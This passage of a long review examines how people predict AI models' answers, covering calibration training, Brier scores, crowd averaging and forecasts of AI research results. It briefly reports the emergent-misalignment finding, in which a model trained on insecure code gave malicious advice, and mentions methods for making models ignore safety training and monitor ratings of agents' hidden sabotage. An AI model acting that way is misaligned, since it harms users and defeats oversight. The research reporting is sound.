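Many target models meet the first condition. In the loan experiment, weighted sums predicted the models' answers very well. Feedback is also easy to provide, because a researcher can run the model and show people its answer. Yet most tests of explanations give people little practice and no feedback. Failure in such a test is better evidence of what beginners can do with an explanation than of what a regular user could learn from it. The workers who predicted the photograph model's answers improved greatly after 50 images with feedback, although heat maps had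 not helped them.

Practice will not remove every failure. Kahneman and Klein observe that formulas tend to beat people in both very irregular and very regular environments. In irregular environments, formulas use weak cues more consistently than people do, and in regular ones, people still have lapses of attention even though the right answer is nearly always obvious.

### When success or failure is informative

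Someone's success at predicting a model is good evidence that they have learned about that particular model if the following conditions hold:

- Their score is well above what they could reach by always giving the most common answer, by repeating the original answer, or by solving the task themselves.
- The test includes many inputs on which the target model is wrong or departs from its usual behavior.
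- An explanation that only leaks the answer or names the classes does not produce the same gain, and neither does another model's explanation.
- They also do well on varied inputs, and not only on those that closely resemble the explained ones.

Even then, they may know only what the model does and not why. Showing that they know why would require testing their predictions on changes that separate the real cause from the things that usually accompany it. They may also miss the model's mistakes despite predicting it well, as the apartment experiment showed.

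A failure to improve is good evidence that an explanation had little to teach if these conditions hold:

- The target model's answers are consistent enough to predict, and predictors had room to improve.
- There are enough predictions to rule out a gain large enough to matter, with separate results for the target model's right and wrong answers.
- Predictors gave probabilities, and these did not improve either.
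- The predictors could see the explanation while they worked and had the time and skill to use it.
- A formula fitted to their predictions does no better with the explanation than without it.
- A different explanation, already known to be good, does help the same kind of people on the same task.

The last condition is the easiest to add to an existing experiment. Without it, a researcher cannot tell whether an explanation was useless or whether no explanation could have helped on that test. Hong and Roth's study had no such comparison and too few predictions per person to estimate anyone's weights. Its result is therefore evidence that students with no practice gained little from GPT-4's explanations, but only weak evidence that there was little to learn from them.

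## Confidence, feedback and calibration training

Someone who is unsure what a target model will answer can give a probability instead of a yes or no. A person who has read the heart model's explanation might say there is a 70 percent chance it will answer NO for the older patient. One answer isn't enough to judge that estimate, but out of 100 such forecasts, about 70 should come true. *Calibration* is this agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that prove correct. People are overconfident if only half of their 70 percent forecasts come true, and underconfident if nine in ten do.

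### Scoring stated confidence

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an event, $f_i$, and the outcome, $d_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - d_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose a predictor is right 63 percent of the time, about as often as Hong and Roth's volunteers, but always claims to be 90 percent sure. Each correct prediction adds $(.9-1)^2 = .01$ and each wrong one adds $(.9-0)^2 = .81$, so the average is .63 × .01 + .37 × .81, or about .31. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50 percent would score .25. The same predictor would score about .23 by saying 63 percent every time.

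To see where a score comes from, one can group together all the predictions with the same stated probability. If group $k$ has $n_k$ predictions with stated probability $f_k$, the event happened in a share $\bar{o}_k$ of them, and it happened in a share $\bar{o}$ of all $N$ predictions, then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}).$$

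The first term is the calibration error. The second measures *discrimination*, or how well the stated probabilities separate cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. The third depends only on how common the event is, so if the event is "my prediction is right", it depends on the predictor's accuracy.

The table shows how the predictor in the example could improve.

| Predictions correct | Stated confidence | Brier score |
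|---|---|---|
| 63% | Always 90% | .31 |
| 63% | Always 63% | .23 |
| 63% | 76% on the half where that is accurate, 50% on the rest | .22 |
| 76% | Always 76% | .18 |

From the first row to the second, the predictor learns nothing about the model and only states a more realistic confidence level. In the third row, the predictor can also tell which predictions are more likely to be right. In the last row, the predictor knows the model better and so gets more answers right.

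For yes-or-no questions, asking people for the probability that the model will answer yes is better than asking how sure they are of their guess. Suppose a well-calibrated predictor gives a 75 percent chance of yes for half the questions and 25 percent for the other half. These forecasts distinguish questions the model is likely to answer yes from those it is likely to answer no. But if a researcher records each forecast as "75 percent sure of my guess", they all get the same number and the predictor seems to have no discrimination.

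### More information and more confidence

Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965) is the classic demonstration that people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Oskamp gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students, a real patient's history in four installments. After each installment, they answered the same 25 questions about the patient's behavior and attitudes and stated how confident they were. Each question had five options, so random guessing would have given 20 percent. The judges answered 26 percent correctly after the first installment and 28 percent after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent.

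People are also overconfident when they predict what someone else will choose, which is closer to predicting a model's behavior. In the five studies in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990), people predicted which of two responses a particular peer would give in each situation, and gave a probability for each prediction.

Confidence about what an AI system will answer is different from confidence that the answer is correct. Someone might be 95 percent sure that the heart model will answer NO about a patient and also think that NO is probably the wrong diagnosis.

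In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring between .59 and .60 on a measure where .5 is no better than guessing. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers scored between .75 and .78 on the same measure, so they contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

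Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and the model's stated certainty. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. They scored .54 with long explanations and .57 with the shortest responses, a difference that could be due to chance.

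People were less confident in a response when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A developer could therefore make users' confidence in a model's answers more accurate by changing the model's wording, without training the users, though this would not necessarily help them predict its next answer.

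Prior knowledge may change how explanations affect confidence. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which members of the public and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images with an AI's help and rated their confidence in their own diagnoses. Written explanations often made the public more confident whether or not the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, its answer reduced their accuracy by 14.6 percent without an explanation and by 21.1 percent with one. Among physicians, explanations did not significantly change how much the AI's answer helped, but the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

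The physicians could compare an explanation with what they already knew about skin disease. Few people know as much about how a particular language model behaves, so someone trying to predict a model's behavior from its explanation may be more like a member of the public in this study.

Hong and Roth measured people's confidence in their predictions of a model. When people read explanations, their confidence rose far more clearly than their accuracy, which is the same pattern Oskamp found. But a 4 on the five-point scale doesn't correspond to a particular probability, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people ended up overconfident, or by how much.

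### Training people to state better probabilities

Weather forecasters, experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors are all well calibrated in their own fields. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, point out that all three groups get timely feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and repeats this for years. These conditions favor skilled intuition in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much feedback contributes by itself.

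In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tried to teach the same skill in the laboratory. People answered 200 two-choice general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and gave a probability that each answer was right. After each session, they saw a graph comparing their stated probabilities with how often they had been right, along with their Brier score and a measure of their overconfidence. An experimenter discussed these results with them for five to ten minutes.

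Participants' calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The training had no effect on discrimination.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested that people had mainly learned to adjust the numbers they reported. Someone who finds out that their 90 percent answers are right 75 percent of the time can start saying 75 percent without thinking differently about the questions. This would explain why one round was nearly enough and why transfer was limited, since the right adjustment for one task may be wrong for another.

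Kelly and Mandel tested a modern commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three or four hours, includes six tests with feedback, and teaches two techniques. In the *equivalent bet test*, people imagine choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if their answer is right and a spin of a wheel that has a known chance of paying $1,000. Someone who says they are 90 percent sure but prefers a wheel with a 90 percent chance is less sure than they claimed, and should lower their number until they have no preference. In a *premortem*, people assume that their answer is wrong and try to explain why.

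Before and after the course, the analysts answered two kinds of question about city populations. For one, they gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the true population. For the other, they judged whether a statement comparing two cities was true and said how confident they were. They were overconfident about the ranges before training and much better calibrated afterward. But they were underconfident about the true-or-false statements, and training made them more underconfident. An analyst who improved more on one task was no more likely to improve on the other.

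The training seems to have made the analysts less confident about everything, instead of teaching them when to be confident. This would be easy to miss in the average over both tasks, where overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy, in either direction, was still 19 points. Kelly and Mandel note that the course materials discuss overconfidence much more than underconfidence. They had no untrained group for comparison, although practice alone would not readily explain why calibration improved on one task and got worse on the other.

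A general habit of stating lower confidence would help people with difficult predictions about AI systems and hurt them with easy ones. For example, someone who knows that a model classifies nearly every loan applicant as a bad risk should be very confident that it will classify the next one the same way.

### Knowledge and confidence need different training

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared training in confidence with training in the subject. They asked 84 students with little knowledge of art to look at slides of artworks and give the probability that each came from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, one group got individual feedback on their calibration, with a graph and advice. A second group heard a half-hour lecture on recognizing art from each period, followed by a group quiz. A third group did an unrelated task. Everyone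 then judged another 100 slides. The table shows the results for the harder half of the slides.

| Training | Correct | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 | .048 → .039 | .293 → .259 |
| Art history lecture | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 | .054 → .092 | .287 → .233 |
| None | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 | .055 → .056 | .286 → .273 |

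Feedback reduced people's overconfidence but didn't make them better at telling the periods apart. The lecture did, but without reducing overconfidence. On the easier slides, it helped people get more answers right but raised their confidence even more, so their overconfidence grew from 4 points to 11.

The evidence that the feedback worked is a little weaker than the table suggests. On a broader measure that counts every kind of calibration error, the feedback group did not improve significantly more than the group with no training.

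An explanation of an AI system is more like the lecture than the feedback, because it gives people information about what they have to predict but not about how good their predictions are. Even an excellent explanation might therefore leave readers overconfident, and a researcher who wants to correct this would also have to show them how accurate their own predictions have been.

An explanation can also seem to improve calibration when it has only made the task easier. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In an earlier experiment that Stone and Opel describe, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed some people samples of European and American handwriting before asking them to tell the two apart. These people were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for people who had not seen the samples, and they were also better calibrated. Lichtenstein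 and Fischhoff concluded that the people who saw the samples were no better at judging their own confidence, and that their accuracy had risen to match it. Stone and Opel used both hard and easy slides so that they could detect this effect.

### A training program that improved both

The best evidence that brief training can produce lasting gains comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, when participants gave probabilities for 199 political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to about 45 minutes of online training at the start of the year.

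The training warned people about overconfidence, but it also taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average estimates from polls, experts and statistical models. All forecasters, trained or not, could see their Brier scores during the tournament, so the training's effect came on top of any benefit from that feedback.

Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Someone who always says 50 percent on two-outcome questions scores .50. The table shows the average scores of people who forecast alone.

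| Forecasts made in | Year 1, untrained | Year 1, trained | Year 2, untrained | Year 2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | .44 | .40 | .46 | .42 |
| Middle two weeks | .40 | .36 | .39 | .36 |
| Last week | .31 | .29 | .26 | .24 |

The gains from training were modest, and the passage of time improved forecasts much more. But the trained forecasters' advantage lasted through tournament years of eight to ten months, and training improved both calibration and discrimination. *Training for calibration* had improved only calibration, probably because feedback on people's confidence doesn't show them how to answer the next question.

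*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) extends the results to four years. Training improved Brier scores by about 10 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second, 6 percent in the third and 7 percent in the fourth. The questions were new each year, so people were not just learning specific answers. But they were making the same general kind of forecast, and the tournament did not test whether the training helped with anything else.

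In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principles from their training they had used for a forecast. Those who said they had compared the event with similar past events were more accurate. Using the lessons on politics, which the researchers had added in the third year, was not linked to greater accuracy. These are only correlations, since people chose which principles to use and may have chosen differently for easy and hard questions. People who had taken part in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers.

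The advice to start from similar past cases is easy to apply to AI systems. In Hase and Potts's experiment, one group of hints changed the model's answer only 16 percent of the time, a figure that a vivid explanation of a single answer would not include. Someone predicting the effect of another hint of that kind should start at 16 percent and move far from it only for a good reason.

### Learning the habits of one model

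The calibration training experiments described above used questions about general knowledge, city populations, works of art and world politics. None involved predicting an AI system's behavior, so they support using the training for that task only by analogy.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues came closer when they showed people a photograph model's result after every practice prediction. This is *outcome feedback*, which tells people whether a particular prediction was right rather than how their confidence compares with their accuracy over many predictions. Participants also saw a running total of their score.

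The 13-point gain in predicting whether the model would be right shows that feedback helped people tell its successes from its failures. They did this by learning about that particular model. For example, on questions about how many people were in a picture, they noticed that the model was bad at detailed counting and based its answer on the general layout of the scene. Participants did not give probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether their confidence became more realistic.

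Research on other tasks doesn't settle this either. Kelly and Mandel cite some studies in which outcome feedback improved calibration, and one in which adding feedback about overall performance didn't improve it further. In other studies, people overcorrected and became underconfident, or became more overconfident because the answers seemed obvious once they had seen them. A researcher could test this with AI systems by asking people for a probability with each prediction and comparing those who see only the model's answers with those who also see a graph of their own calibration.

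Chandrasekaran and colleagues let each person take part only once, because they expected familiarity with the model to carry over from one question to another. They did not measure how much would carry over, or whether it would still help after a developer changed the model.

That probably depends on where a habit comes from. The photograph model tended to answer "white" when asked about a color, partly because "white" was a common answer in its training data. A new version trained on the same data might keep the habit, while one trained on more balanced data might lose it. If the habit disappeared, people who had learned to expect it could predict the new version's answers less accurately than people who had never seen the model.

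Their confidence would be out of date too. Suppose a user predicts the old version correctly 90 percent of the time and states 90 percent confidence. The user is well calibrated, with a Brier score of .09. If the update reduces the user's accuracy to 63 percent and the user still states 90 percent confidence, the user is now badly overconfident and the score rises to .31, the same as that of the overconfident predictor in the first example.

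The habit of starting from past frequencies should remain useful after a model update more than knowledge of particular quirks, because it doesn't depend on how any one model behaves. Researchers would still need to measure the frequencies again. They could test this by training people on one version of a model, then having them predict the next version alongside people with no training. Some of the trained group's knowledge would have carried over if they were more accurate, but the training would have become a disadvantage if they were more confident without being more accurate.

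A user can detect a large loss of accuracy with fairly few predictions. With 50 predictions and a true accuracy of 63 percent, the standard error is $\sqrt{.63 \times .37/50}$, or about 7 percentage points, so a fall from 90 to 63 percent would be easy to detect. Reliably detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent would take several hundred predictions.

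## Combining the predictions of several people

An alternative to training one person to predict better is to ask several people and combine their answers. If ten people estimate the probability that the heart model will answer NO for the older patient, some will guess too high and others too low, and averaging their estimates cancels part of these errors.

### Why averaging helps, and when it stops

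How much error cancels depends on how alike people's errors are. Suppose that $n$ people are equally good, that each person's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2\Big] = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

The first term in the square brackets comes from each person's own error and the second from the errors that pairs of people share. The table shows how much of one person's error variance remains after averaging.

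| Correlation between errors | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| .3 | 65% | 44% | 37% | 30% |
| .8 | 90% | 84% | 82% | 80% |

With a correlation of .8, averaging even a very large number of estimates removes only a fifth of the variance. The formula also leaves out bias. If everyone's estimate is 10 points too high, the average will be too.

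*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) credits Hogarth with showing in 1978 that less expert but independent judges can beat better judges who make similar errors. By the formula, if ten people's errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of .8, the error of their average prediction has a variance of .82. That variance falls to .74 for ten less accurate people whose errors each have a variance of 2 but a correlation of .3.

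Goldberg's 29 psychologists probably made many of the same errors, since averaging their ratings improved accuracy only a little, and the average was still much less accurate than the best formula.

### Majority votes

Many tests of explanations ask for a yes or no, so a group would vote instead of averaging. If five people predict independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

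$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2.$$

If five people each answer correctly with probability $p = .63$, roughly the accuracy of Hong and Roth's volunteers with explanations, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is correct with probability .73. Voting doesn't help on questions where something misleads all five in the same way, because they all give the same wrong answer.

A majority vote can lower accuracy. When an "if" clause reversed an assumption, Hong and Roth's volunteers were right only 40 percent of the time with explanations. Five independent people with that accuracy would produce a correct majority only 32 percent of the time, because voting favors the more common answer. If people are equally accurate on all questions of the same type, five-person votes would be right about 69 percent of the time across the study's seven question types.

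### Noise in forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project's data give an idea of how much error averaging could remove. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) split forecasting error into three parts. They illustrate these with someone predicting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads, which has a probability of 25 percent. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time gives 36 percent, which is bias. A forecaster who sees the first toss gives 50 percent after heads and 0 percent after tails, and this variation reflects information. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also gives 50 or 0 percent, but this variation is noise.

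The researchers compared groups' forecasts as they stood 30 days before each question's outcome was known. The table gives the model's estimate of how much each change reduced the comparison group's Brier score.

| What changed | Through less noise | Through less bias | Through more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who forecast alone | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
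| Moving from trained teams to teams of top forecasters | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

Nearly all the benefit of training comes from reducing noise, although its designers meant it to reduce biases. Noise reduction also accounts for about half of the benefit in the other two rows. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all noise would cut the Brier score by roughly 50 percent, while removing all bias or supplying all the missing information would each cut it by roughly 25 percent. They acknowledge that if their model leaves out a systematic error, the results could count that error as noise.

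In that study, each forecaster's predictions counted separately, even in teams. The same researchers examined averaging in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2023). Among untrained people who forecast alone, averaging improved the Brier score by about .07 by reducing noise, but about .02 of that gain was lost because the average was more biased and less informative than individual forecasts. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped only a little, as expected from the variance formula.

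### Extremizing

Averaging biases predictions toward 50 percent because a probability can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. When the evidence justifies 95 percent, noise can lower a person's forecast by as much as 95 points but raise it by only 5, so the average is too low.

The average can also be too cautious when people know different things. Suppose three forecasters start at 50 percent, and each then learns a separate fact that justifies a forecast of 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. If the facts are independent evidence, someone who knew all three would multiply the odds and get $(7/3)^3$, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93 percent. The average of the three forecasts is still 70 percent.

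*Extremizing* corrects for this by moving the combined forecast away from 50 percent. One version converts each probability to a position on the normal curve, averages the positions to get $\bar{P}$, and converts the result back:

$$p_{\text{group}} = \Phi(a + b\bar{P}).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and researchers choose $a$ and $b$ using questions whose outcomes they already know. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1.5$, a group average equivalent to 70 percent becomes 78 percent.

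The Good Judgment Project's researchers also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better past scores. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the project's forecasts with a prediction market, in which people trade bets on events and the price serves as a probability. The market was more accurate than a simple average of forecasts, but the teams' combined forecasts were more accurate than the market once they had been weighted in this way and extremized.

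Extremizing is risky when everyone has the same evidence. The 2023 paper tested a method that treats some disagreement as a sign that forecasters know different things. The method did worse than a form of ordinary averaging when nearly all the forecasters came from one team, since teammates had already shared what they knew. People who read the same explanation of a model's answer are in a similar position. If three of them each say 70 percent, they may have only one piece of evidence between them, and raising the combined forecast to 93 percent would be a mistake.

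### Forecasts of experiments

Predicting how a model will respond to a changed prompt is a lot like predicting the result of an experiment. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 treatments, such as different payments, would affect people's effort on a task. As Pope describes it, the task was to press the A and B keys quickly. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts.

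The experts' academic rank, citations and field did not correlate with their accuracy, so picking the best experts in advance would have been hard. The experts' forecasts were closer to the results than those of nonexperts, but the experts were no better at ranking the treatments by effectiveness.

The Living Library's *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* describes a broader test, with 863 experts and experiments in four countries. Individual experts identified the more effective of two policies 65 percent of the time, and the average forecast of 30 experts did so 86 percent of the time. If 30 people each had a 65 percent chance of being right on every comparison and voted independently, their majority would be right about 95 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the experts' forecasts were averaged, not counted as votes, but the shortfall suggests that the experts made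 some of the same mistakes.

### Errors that people share about AI systems

People who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do simple sums, so someone who sees a language model solve a hard problem may expect it to solve easy ones. If most people reason this way and the model fails on easy problems, averaging their predictions won't correct their shared error.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this sort of reasoning. They asked people to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks.

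For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. A program trained on the text of the questions predicted which pairs would change people's estimates with a score of .81, where .5 is no better than guessing. People's expectations therefore have a common structure, so their errors probably do too. For example, people who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong.

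Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how a more capable model can do worse in practice. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may also give it single-variable ones, and it will then make more mistakes than the first.

To test this on eight real models, they scored people's expectations with

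$$\ell_\alpha = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $b$ is a person's estimated belief that the model will be right, $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the model's wrong answers count. They then rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 suits a user who relies on a model when it seems more than 50 percent likely to be right, and setting it to 99 suits one who insists on 99 percent. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight for the first user, at .569, and the worst for the second, at .379.

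The second result is weaker than it sounds. The best model for the cautious user, the much smaller Alpaca, scored .392, only .013 more than GPT-4. When $\alpha$ is 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions that the model got wrong. The scores imply that people thought those wrong answers had a little over a 60 percent chance of being right, whichever model had produced them. The researchers also used only 500 sampled pairs of questions and estimated people's beliefs with the trained program. The study is better evidence that people overrate models in a consistent way than that they overrated GPT-4 the most.

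Forecasts of AI progress have shown a shared error in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some experts in the subject and others with excellent forecasting records. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But both groups badly underestimated AI progress on four measures. On average, the experts had assigned a probability of 24.6 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and the skilled forecasters 9.7 percent. The median forecasts were also no more accurate than a formula that extended current trends.

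### Researchers' forecasts of AI results

In 2025, researchers reported that training a language model to write insecure code without warning the user made it misbehave in many unrelated ways, such as giving malicious advice and praising Nazis. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result on a long list would be. The list mixed the real results with plausible alternatives, which made it harder for respondents to claim in hindsight that they had expected the real ones.

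Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that survey respondents found the results highly surprising. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the survey was small and that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. Ratings of surprise are not probabilities, so they can't be scored as forecasts. The effect also drew attention because it was surprising, so a fair test of researchers' foresight would need to include ordinary results too.

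Wen, Si and colleagues measured the accuracy of a pooled forecast in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They showed specialists two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had done better in published tests. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority choice was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance. The researchers also trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. It was right 64.4 percent of the time.

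The specialists seem to have had little knowledge to pool. Each agreed with the majority 75.1 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of consensus. Each person's vote counts toward the majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with it 69 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate specialist on each of the five topics. These specialists were right 60.0 percent of the time, which isn't evidence of skill, because the best of five coin-tossers would average about 69 percent on nine pairs.

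People have done better on other questions about AI research. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people who read packets of evidence were right on 73.0 percent of yes-or-no questions about AI-related advances. These questions may have been easier than choosing between two methods that were both good enough to appear in a published comparison.

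AI predictors can share errors too, though the error is easy to misread. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five recent models how much each of 288 proposed changes would alter a machine learning program's score. All five underestimated the effects of the changes that turned out to matter most. When a change moved the score by 2 standard deviations, the best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted about 1.2.

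Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate the size of changes, but any predictor with incomplete information will fall short on the cases that turn out to be most extreme. Whether to extremize a model's predictions depends instead on the average actual effect when the model predicts an effect of a given size. We can calculate this from the study's figures, because the slope of a line fitted to predict actual changes from predicted ones equals $R^2$ divided by the slope of the line fitted the other way. The result is .49/.61, or about .80, for Opus 5.5 and between .62 and .72 for the other four models. When Opus 5.5 predicted an effect of 1, the actual effect therefore averaged about .8, so its predictions were already too extreme and extremizing would have made them worse. Averaging several models' predictions might help, because it would cancel some of the noise that spreads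 them out.

### Independent answers and different explanations

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether people should discuss their predictions before combining them. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, cite some in which people followed one another to wrong answers and others in which small groups became more accurate by talking. Their own experiments used three small language models from different companies. Each model first answered alone, then exchanged short messages with the others until all three agreed.

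When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar, the average of their first answers had a squared error of .195 on a logarithmic scale, compared with .164 for the answer they agreed on. In another experiment, the models rated how suspicious an AI agent's actions were. On the 25 records that contained hidden sabotage, the agreed ratings were again more accurate than the average of the first ones. Discussion among three copies of the same model brought no improvement.

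Someone who wants a group to predict a target model should therefore collect everyone's probability before anyone talks, and choose people or AI predictors who are likely to make different mistakes. Even then, the predictors may make the same mistakes if they all read the same text. Mayne and colleagues used five predictors from three developers, and sometimes all five were wrong after reading the same explanation.

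Giving people different explanations might reduce this shared error. One person could read the model's own account, another a list of influential features, and another the model's answers to similar questions. Some people would get less useful material and make worse predictions. With ten people, lowering the correlation between errors from .8 to .3 would still make the average more accurate, as long as each person's error variance increased by a factor of less than about 2.2 (.82/.37). The experiments on explanations scored predictors separately instead of pooling their answers, so they don't show how much different explanations would lower the correlation.

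A group's accuracy is poor evidence of what any member understands about the model, because voting can raise it even when nobody has learned anything. An explanation can also make the group less accurate while making every member more accurate. Suppose five people predict independently, each with 63 percent accuracy, so that their majority vote is right 73 percent of the time. If an explanation raises each person's accuracy to 68 percent but leads them all to the same answer every time, the majority's accuracy falls to 68 percent. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation taught people something therefore have to score each person separately.

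## Formulas, checklists and test runs as aids to prediction

People who pool their forecasts still have to combine the facts in their heads before they do so. An aid can do some or all of that work. The most limited aids give the predictor a single number to start from. The most extensive aid is a test run, in which someone runs the target model on the new input and reads its answer, leaving the predictor almost nothing to do.

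### Base rates for each kind of input

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. To find one, a predictor needs a record of the target model's past answers, sorted by kind of input. The sorting makes a big difference. Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked people to predict the exact answers of a model that answers questions about photographs. Always guessing the model's most common answer overall, "no", would have been right 13.4 percent of the time. Guessing its most common answer to each question would have been right 31.4 percent of the time.

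Language models also need base rates when they predict their own performance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it, and every model overestimated its success rate. In *RPRA* (2026), models predicted how a judge would rate their answers. Small models typically did no better than chance, but their predictions improved considerably when they had a "report card" that let them match each query to their skills.

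A predictor can also combine a base rate with a few test results. In *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat each run of a program as a coin flip with an unknown chance of success. The best forecast then depends on the results so far and on how success rates have varied among similar programs. They found that ordinary computer programs tend to work either every time or never, while prompts given to a language model have widely varying success rates and are often nearly right.

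If a program can only work always or never, one successful run shows that it always works. If instead every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after $k$ successes in $n$ runs is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Three successes in three runs then justify forecasting an 80 percent chance that the next run succeeds.

A base rate gives the same forecast for every input of the same kind, so the predictor has to look at the input itself to tell whether it will be an exception.

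### Checklists and structured scoring

A checklist only requires someone to list the relevant cues in advance, and it makes predictors less likely to overlook one. For an edited prompt, it could include whether the edit changes the order of the options, a name, a default setting or an opinion the user has stated. Each of these affected a model's behavior in experiments by Karvonen and colleagues. Predictors still have to use their own judgment to weigh the cues, so a checklist can't remove all inconsistency.

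The best evidence on checklists comes from forecasts of violence. In *structured professional judgment*, an evaluator rates a fixed set of risk factors and then gives an overall opinion instead of adding up the ratings. Palo Alto University's overview describes a 2008 survey of 113 studies that found these opinions predicted about as well as formulas did. A 2012 review of 73 samples with 24,827 people found no significant difference between the two kinds of tool.

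These results suggest that experts lose less accuracy when they must rate each factor first. They don't prove that the final step of judgment is harmless, since a difference can exist without being statistically significant. But neither kind of tool is precise. In the 2012 review, only 41 percent of people rated high risk for violence went on to commit a violent offense. Of those rated low risk, 91 percent did not, but that figure is high partly because most people in the samples committed no violent offense.

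The overview also reports that studies by a tool's designers found about twice the predictive validity that independent studies did. Whoever designs a checklist for an AI system should therefore have someone else test the checklist.

### Adding up points

A predictor who has rated the cues can add up the ratings instead of weighing them by feel. Dawes's results with equal weights suggest a simple procedure:

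1. List five to ten facts that might move the target model's answer, and write down which way each should move it.
2. Score each fact separately as 0 or 1, before forming an opinion about the whole case.
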